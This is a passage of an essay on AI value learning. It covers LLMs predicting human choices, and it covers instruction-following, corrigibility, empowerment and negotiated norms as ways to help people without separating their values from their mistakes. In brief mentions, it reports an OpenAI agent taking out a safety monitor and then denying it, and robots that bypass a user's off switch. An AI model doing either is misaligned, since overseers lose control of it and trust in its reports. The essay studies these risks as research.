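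The abstraction could also fail altogether. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* considers an extreme case where nobody can faithfully translate human concepts into an AI's internal ones, and concludes that full value alignment would not be achievable in that case.

### Predicting what people choose

Experiments can show some of what models have learned, but different experiments test different abilities. A model that predicts people's choices may not attribute the same wants and mistakes to them that other people would. Even if it does, it may be wrong where people disagree or all share a bias.

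Early results on prediction were poor. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested models from 2024 on 9,831 choices that people had made between gambles. A typical question might offer $5 for certain or a 60% chance of $10. The gamble has the higher expected value, $6, but many people prefer the certain $5. People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with always taking the higher expected value. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what people would choose, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with that rule and only 0.61 with the real choices. Its predictions of what monkeys would choose were closer to the real human choices than its predictions for people were.

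More training can correct much of this. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) created Centaur by further training Llama 3.1, an open language model, on data from 160 psychology experiments, with 60,092 participants and 10.7 million choices. When tested on people who weren't in its training data, Centaur typically gave the choice they made a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for the original Llama and 57% for psychologists' specialised models. It beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also kept its advantage when a task about spaceships was changed to one about magic carpets, and it predicted people's answers in a logic test better than Llama did, although its training included no logic experiments.

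General-purpose models can also forecast how groups will respond. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, published in *Nature* in 2026, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments. Its predictions of 469 effects were about as accurate as human judges' pooled forecasts but overestimated the size of the effects.

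Centaur's critics doubt that it explains anything. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and argues that the same approach would fit almost any data with regular patterns. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur predicted people's moves in economic games with 64% accuracy and an artificial agent's with 35%, but this doesn't answer the criticism, because Centaur's training data came from people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a test of outputs alone could fail to distinguish a system that thinks from one that doesn't.

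*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) gives this worry some support. In the study, 12 models chose between cheaper and better versions of products such as jam. Like people, every model chose the better version more often when the purchase sounded like a treat than when it sounded like a chore. According to the theory being tested, people do this because a treat makes them care more about quality and less about price. Only 26% of the combinations of model and cue showed both changes.

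Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, points out that loss aversion, inattention and noise can all fit the same risky choice. A system that predicts the choice and then adds a persuasive explanation may not have identified what caused it. The criticism is fair, though Binz and colleagues mainly present Centaur as a tool for developing theories. A more basic limitation for value learning is that nothing in Centaur's training marks a choice as a mistake. Centaur gives a better estimate of people's policy, but Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows the policy perfectly and still can't separate values from mistakes without further assumptions.

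### Attributing wants and errors as people do

Liu and colleagues also tested inferences about what people want. They described 47 choices between groups of sweets and asked how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. Someone who takes that sweet over two others probably likes it more than someone who had no alternative. GPT-4o's ranking of the choices correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking, and at 0.87 when electric shocks replaced the sweets.

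This is impressive, but the test wasn't designed to include people making mistakes. Mistakes make the task harder because the model has to keep the person's beliefs separate from the facts. *Can large language models reproduce humans’ perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?* summarises a comparison between GPT-4 and 1,907 people. GPT-4 did as well as they did on stories about false beliefs, and did worse only at recognising social blunders. *CoMMET* (2026) found that newer models were nearly perfect on simple tasks but did much worse when they had to explain why somebody acted. In one task, a child looks for an object where they believe it is and doesn't find it. Models often failed to work out where it really was. Models released since then may do better.

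*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) comes closer to Ana's case. The researchers started from 500 planning problems and gave simulated people false beliefs about them. They kept only cases where the person's plan would work if those beliefs were true but fails in reality. Four language models had to identify the person's goals, either immediately or after questioning a fifth model that played the person. But the four models received both the true description of the task and the person's mistaken one. An assistant that already knew Ana believed the river road took 39 minutes could easily work out how much she values the view.

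Models can also infer too much from behaviour. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) described two imaginary currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and said that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anybody would take the larger amount, so this doesn't show that people like Tenits more. Yet GPT-4o drew that conclusion in every response, and both GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 then favoured Tenits themselves. These are older models, but the error matters because a value learner that makes it will infer preferences that people don't have.

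The problem extends beyond made-up currencies. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) tested a system that infers real users' motives from what they do, and found that it tended to overinterpret them. One participant called its conclusions "dramatized". In *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants* (2026), a user worries that Caleb, an eager new colleague, is after their job. Mistral 3.5 replies that Caleb is "embedding himself in the workflow" so that he will eventually control it. Across such conversations, judgements improved until about the fourth turn as users added evidence, then levelled off or got worse as bias accumulated.

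### Where people disagree or share a bias

Agreement with human judges is a reasonable test as long as the judges are right. But Liu and colleagues note that people also treat others as more rational than they are, so a model that closely matches people's inferences probably inherits this error. Most onlookers who saw Ana on the ring road every evening would conclude that she preferred it. A model that reached the same conclusion would get a perfect score on this test even if they were wrong.

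Models have also read decades of research on the planning fallacy, anchoring and other biases, so a model could be better than most people at recognising why the student keeps missing deadlines. This is perhaps the best reason to expect models to improve on ordinary judgement. But reading that something is a bias doesn't always stop a model from copying it. In Yechiam and Tarabeih's experiment, GPT-4o gave losses about 9% more weight than gains when it had no paper to read, and 79% more after it read the summary of a paper reporting strong loss aversion. It was instructed to answer using only the information provided, so some of the increase may have come from following that instruction.

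Research can't settle disagreements about what matters. Masha, the former believer, still separates meat from dairy. Some writers would call this a leftover habit, and others would call it a value. A model could describe both views fairly, but it would need a further assumption to choose between them. If it followed the majority, people who write a lot would have more influence over its decisions about Masha's food than people who don't.

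Some communities also have standards that no training text describes. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) placed a language-model agent in a group whose members shared their reasoning only with agents that followed an unstated rule, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". The newcomer rarely learned the rule when it had only a memory of earlier discussions, even when a much stronger model generated its replies. Adding components designed to look for rules helped considerably, but agents then also copied the group's irrelevant habits, and kept doing so even when they were penalized for it. The rules were deliberately arbitrary, so the results may not apply to more meaningful customs. Still, an assistant with this weakness could mistake a family's habits for things the family cares about.

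### Knowing values and pursuing them

A con artist may understand a victim's wishes better than the victim's friends do. Similarly, an AI could have an excellent model of human values but use it only to predict people or win their approval.

Many researchers now think that understanding human values is the easier part. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left a job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough, says that a model trained on human text "understands human values fairly innately now". Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, warns in the same article that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet.

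The second step of Wentworth's argument deals with this problem. Developers train a system on an imperfect record of what people want. In RLHF, for instance, the record shows what raters approve of. A system that already had a simple representation of human values could use it to predict the record fairly well. It could do even better by learning how the raters go wrong, for example that they favour confident promises about sleep supplements. Wentworth hopes the record could be good enough to point to human values but too noisy for the system to learn the raters' particular errors. He isn't sure that any record would meet both conditions.

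Wentworth gave the second step only a 10–20% chance even if the first succeeded, so he put the chance of the whole path working at about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. His main worry was that developers would keep whichever systems seemed to work, and so select for looking good. These are one researcher's rough guesses, but the low figure for the second step is a reason not to assume that a model is aligned because it can discuss ethics well.

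*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) and *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) both cite studies in which the values that models stated differed from those their choices expressed. Developers who want to explain this gap face the unidentifiability objection themselves, because a model may be pursuing something other than its stated values or pursuing those values badly, and its behaviour alone won't show which. They could look for the representation of values inside the model, but Wentworth doubts that we would recognise it, since we don't know what kind of object human values are.

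If a model does pursue the values it has learned from us, the sign flip is no longer a serious worry, because hardly anything people write suggests that they want the opposite of what they seem to want. The model also wouldn't have to force human values into a reward function, which Wentworth considers an advantage over IRL. It could tell Ana that the river road takes 35 minutes and would know not to delete the student's draft.

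The model would still need a way to handle Masha's lunch, as well as errors that nearly everyone makes and nobody has noticed. It would also need to handle choices that no one has written about, such as whether to offer people a drug that removes boredom. Our shared habits of judging each other developed among people with roughly the same abilities and options. The model could predict what we would say about the drug, but not whether we would be mistaken.

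## Can an AI be safe and useful without separating values from mistakes?

At eleven at night, Tom tells his AI assistant to send his manager a furious email. The assistant predicts from years of his messages that he will regret it by morning. The email may be a mistake made in anger, or Tom may have a complaint that he ought to make but will be too timid to raise the next day. His behaviour fits both explanations, but the assistant may be able to treat him well without deciding which is true.

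Rohin Shah, who worked on learning human biases from data, is hopeful that an AI can be safe and useful without separating values from mistakes. He agrees that researchers are confused about human values, but he doesn't think they need to resolve the confusion, or even choose a framework for learning values, before running an AI system. He and his friends are confused about human values too, and he thinks superintelligent AI systems that were otherwise like his friends would be broadly fine. Another researcher replied that people do little harm mainly because they are ineffective, and that making a friend ten times more intelligent would probably be bad for the world. The researcher compared this to well-meaning dictators whose power magnified their errors. Shah didn't share this intuition, and expected a well-intentioned superintelligence to make some mistakes, but probably not existentially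 catastrophic ones.

A friend of Tom's would probably tell him to sleep on it, and wouldn't need a theory of his values first. Shah is right that good help often doesn't require one. But the friend relies on shared habits of judgement that an AI would have to acquire. Shah also trusts his friends partly because he understands how people work in general, not just because of how his friends behave. He would want similar evidence about an AI, such as what its training rewards.

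### Following instructions and asking first

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, is a practical attempt to make AI safe and useful without separating values from mistakes. The company reorganised it in October 2026 around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Within firm boundaries, the Spec treats instructions as usually the clearest sign of what people value, and leaves the rest to the model's judgement. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need this judgement because they will meet situations their instructions don't cover.

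Tom's request is close to one of OpenAI's examples, in which a user might regret sending an angry email. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that a model risks paternalism if it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". In that example, the model can raise the possible regret and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't act on a guess about the user's later view as if the user had already chosen. So Tom's assistant could ask whether to send the email now or hold it until nine, and send it now if he says so.

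This works because the assistant only has to predict whether Tom will regret the email in order to warn him, and his past behaviour is good evidence for that. The assistant leaves Tom to decide whether his regret would be wiser than his anger, which is a harder question.

Firm limits can also make it unnecessary to separate a user's values from their mistakes. Suppose Tom wants to publish his manager's home address. Mowshowitz reports that the Spec's highest-level rules now emphasise not exposing private information, so the assistant should refuse. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI keeps firm limits where people need protection and lets users and developers change most other rules. Somebody had to choose the limits, but the assistant can apply this one without working out what Tom really wants.

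The difficulty returns when the assistant has to choose what to ask about. People regret late nights, second helpings and much of what they post online, and an assistant that asked about all of these would be too annoying to use. Suppose a question irritates Tom by one point, and sending the email does ten points of harm by his morning standards but none by his night standards. If the assistant is 80% sure that he will regret sending it, asking could prevent eight points of harm on average by his morning standards, but would only irritate him by his night standards. A designer could settle this in advance with a rule, such as always checking before an irreversible step that the user will probably regret. This rule is a normative assumption, but a mild one, since an unnecessary question does only one point of harm.

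Tom's answer may also depend on how the assistant words the question. "You may regret this" and "you have wanted to say this for months" could both be true. If the assistant can predict his reaction to each, it comes close to making the decision for him when it chooses which to show him.

Mowshowitz complains that several considerations already settle many of the Spec's new examples, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email is arguably one of these, because asking is so easy. It would be harder if Tom had told the assistant to handle his correspondence for a month without disturbing him. OpenAI also concedes that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. Constantin notes that OpenAI had disclosed a failure of this kind a week before the update, when an agent of its own took out a safety monitor and later denied it.

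### Accepting correction

An AI that accepts correction and shutdown is called *corrigible*. People could correct such an AI's errors about their values as they noticed them, which seems to offer a way round the problem. But in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' off-switch game, whether a robot accepted correction depended on its model of human error, and a robot that underestimated its user's judgement could act without giving her the chance to switch it off.

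A formal design from early 2026 removes this dependence by giving the AI five separate scores instead of one total. In order of priority, they measure whether it defers to people, keeps its off switch working, tells the truth, avoids irreversible effects and does its task well. The AI compares its options on the first score and moves to the next only to break a tie. If bypassing the user scores 0 for deference and waiting scores 1, the AI waits, no matter how much better it expects to do the task by acting.

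With suitable gaps between the priorities, the best policy for such an AI is provably corrigible over one step or many, whatever planner the person has. If the AI learns the scores or plans its actions imperfectly, the chance of failure grows in proportion to the errors, not exponentially. A companion result supports using such a short list of priorities. It models alignment as a conversation that continues until everyone approximately agrees on every objective. In the worst case, the communication needed grows at least in proportion to the number of objectives, even if everyone is perfectly rational and has unlimited computing power. Agreeing on all human values could therefore require an impossible amount of communication.

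A reader objected that an AI with ranked goals would in practice attend only to the first, because the smallest expected gain in deference would outweigh any amount of useful work. The designer answered that the safety scores cover only the next step, so the AI doesn't have to predict distant consequences. The reader accepted this, but thought it would be hard to build an AI that was short-sighted in the right way. Another reader asked why the list had no rule against killing everyone. The designer replied that the score for irreversible effects covers this, because killing everyone would eliminate many ways for people to intervene. There is also a proof that no general method can verify that an arbitrary, possibly hacked AI will remain corrigible forever, although checks over short periods are feasible.

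This AI would show Tom the email, wait for his approval and then send it. The design guarantees that he stays in control, but he could still regret the email in the morning. The AI also needs a score for how well it does the task. The designer suggests getting this from RLHF, which usually assumes that people are noisily rational. A wrong planner could therefore still lead the AI to write bad emails, but it wouldn't give the AI a reason to resist correction. That would be a major improvement if anyone could train an AI this way. The designers would still have to decide whom the AI obeys, because a guarantee that holds for any planner would keep even a toddler in control.

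### Preserving people's options

An assistant could also try to increase what Tom can do, without inferring what he wants. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed training assistants to increase a person's *empowerment*, meaning control over their environment. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, developed a version that works in more complex environments. They measure empowerment by the *mutual information* between a person's action now and where they end up later:

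I(a; s⁺ | s)

Here s is the current state, a is the person's action and s⁺ is a future state. Suppose someone is equally likely to push either of two doors. If both are jammed, the choice makes no difference, so the mutual information is zero. If an assistant frees the doors and they lead to separate rooms, the mutual information rises to one bit. The assistant can do this without knowing which room the person prefers.

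Myers and colleagues tested their method only with simulated people. In a grid where the person had to reach a goal past movable blocks, the method did about as well as Du and colleagues' with two blocks and much better with five or more. They also tested it in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking video game, with a partner trained by imitation. In a cramped kitchen, their assistant scored 91, compared with 39 for an assistant that inferred a reward and 69 for one that acted at random. These results are impressive for a method that doesn't try to infer the partner's goal.

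Programmers have tried a later version, described in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. A language model estimates how predictable each continuation of a program is. The assistant learns to write the longest continuation whose probability stays above a threshold, then leaves the next decision to the programmer. In a blinded study, 78% of 18 programmers preferred this assistant to an ordinary one limited to short suggestions. The programmers accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the ordinary one's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. The paper tested the assistant only on competitive programming problems, where the goal is unusually clear.

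These methods don't infer a reward, but people's mistakes still affect them. Myers and colleagues measure empowerment using what the person actually does. Ana takes the river road on only 2% of evenings because she has the travel time wrong, so her choice of road carries about 0.14 bits of information, compared with one bit for someone who takes each road equally often. If she never took the river road, closing it wouldn't reduce her measured empowerment. The coding assistant learned from attempted solutions that nobody had filtered for correctness, so it could complete a predictable bug as readily as a predictable correct line. Myers and colleagues also assume noisy rationality in their main theorem, which states that greater empowerment raises a guaranteed minimum on the reward people get. The guarantee holds only on average over a wide range of possible goals.

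An assistant that wanted to keep Tom's options open could have a reason to stop him sending the email, because he might lose his job over it. It could also have a reason to stop him getting married, because an assistant that only counts options can't tell a commitment from a mistake. Myers and colleagues recognise this problem. They write that a family that has a child has fewer choices of holiday, but that an assistant shouldn't get in the family's way.

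It also matters whose options count. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes sharing power fairly across a population, which would include Tom's manager. It measures power using a given model of human behaviour, which can include the limits of people's rationality, so the designer still has to supply something very like a planner.

And people may not want to keep their options open. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with the AI assistant Claude, found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them. The researchers suggest that short-term approval may be a poor guide for training, or that people may have a robust desire to defer to AI. To choose between these explanations, we again have to decide whether people's choices reflect a value or a mistake.

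### Agreeing on norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that developers should align an AI system with norms for its role, negotiated by the people it affects, instead of trying to match Tom's preferences. A system with a narrow job would follow the standards for that job, and a general assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant. One of their arguments is that it's unclear what matching someone's preferences means when those preferences change or conflict between situations, as Tom's do between night and morning.

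A good human secretary might ask Tom once whether to hold the email until morning, and send it if he said no. People who disagree about whether he should confront his manager could still accept that norm. The proposal's main attraction is that agreeing on how an assistant should behave may be much easier than agreeing on what is good for Tom.

But the norms of a role often reflect earlier decisions about what counts as a mistake. A bartender who stops serving a drunk customer is following a norm that exists partly because people decided that such customers don't know what is good for them. Societies have had a long time to settle the norms for bartenders, but only a few years to consider an assistant that has read all of someone's correspondence and can predict their regrets. If the agreed norm is to "act in the user's interests", the assistant still has to work out what those interests are.

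An AI that learned norms only by watching people would face a similar ambiguity. A secretary who sends every angry email without comment could be following the norm or neglecting it. But people can write norms down, argue about them in public and correct an AI that has misunderstood them. The Model Spec is roughly a written norm for the role of an assistant. OpenAI wrote it and, as Constantin reports, asked the public where they disagreed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead want everyone with a stake to help negotiate the norms.

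### Values that people haven't formed yet

Tom may not yet have a settled view on whether to confront his manager. In an online discussion of value learning, one commenter argued that it is normal for people's larger aims to be unsettled in this way. Their narrow values, such as having a nice time or staying in control of their AI systems, may already exist for a system to find. But people form coherent preferences about the long-term future through reflection. Those preferences can't have caused earlier behaviour, so a method that tries to infer them from that behaviour will get them wrong.

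Another commenter objected that these values are already implicit in the process the brain carries out, because if they appeared only at the end of a long reflection, no one would have a reason to care about the result now. The first commenter replied that caring about the reflection is itself a narrow value. This seems right, since Tom can want to think carefully about what kind of employee to be without already having an answer. His conclusion might also depend on whether he talks to his sister or to a colleague first. If so, an assistant couldn't predict it without knowing, or choosing, whom he would talk to first.

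The first commenter also questioned whether ambitious value learning would be worth the trouble. On this view, the only plausible way to do it is through a process of reflection that we trust. But we could then use that process to decide directly what the AI should do, instead of using it to judge how valuable each outcome is and having the AI maximise that value. The two tasks seem about equally hard.

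Standard decision theory lets people learn new facts but treats their values as fixed. A recent extension also lets them refine their values, and includes a theorem about the value of doing so, modelled on the standard theorem about the value of information. Tom may therefore have a reason to wait until morning even if he learns nothing new about his manager overnight.

An assistant that helps people reflect will also influence what they conclude. If its training rewards it for conclusions that are easy to act on, it has a reason to steer people towards them, much like the AI that gave Ana a virtual pet. Designers have to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable. Telling Tom that his manager is ill would probably be fine, but it would not be acceptable to wait until he is exhausted to tell him because he would then be easier to persuade.

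Asking first also becomes less practical as people delegate more. If Tom ran a company and an AI made ten thousand decisions a day for him, he might have time to review twenty. For the rest, the AI would need to estimate what he would approve after thinking about it, and his hurried approvals would be weak evidence of that. Firm limits could rule out some of the worst decisions, and corrigibility would let him stop the AI when he noticed a problem, but neither would help much with a mistake that seemed right to him too.
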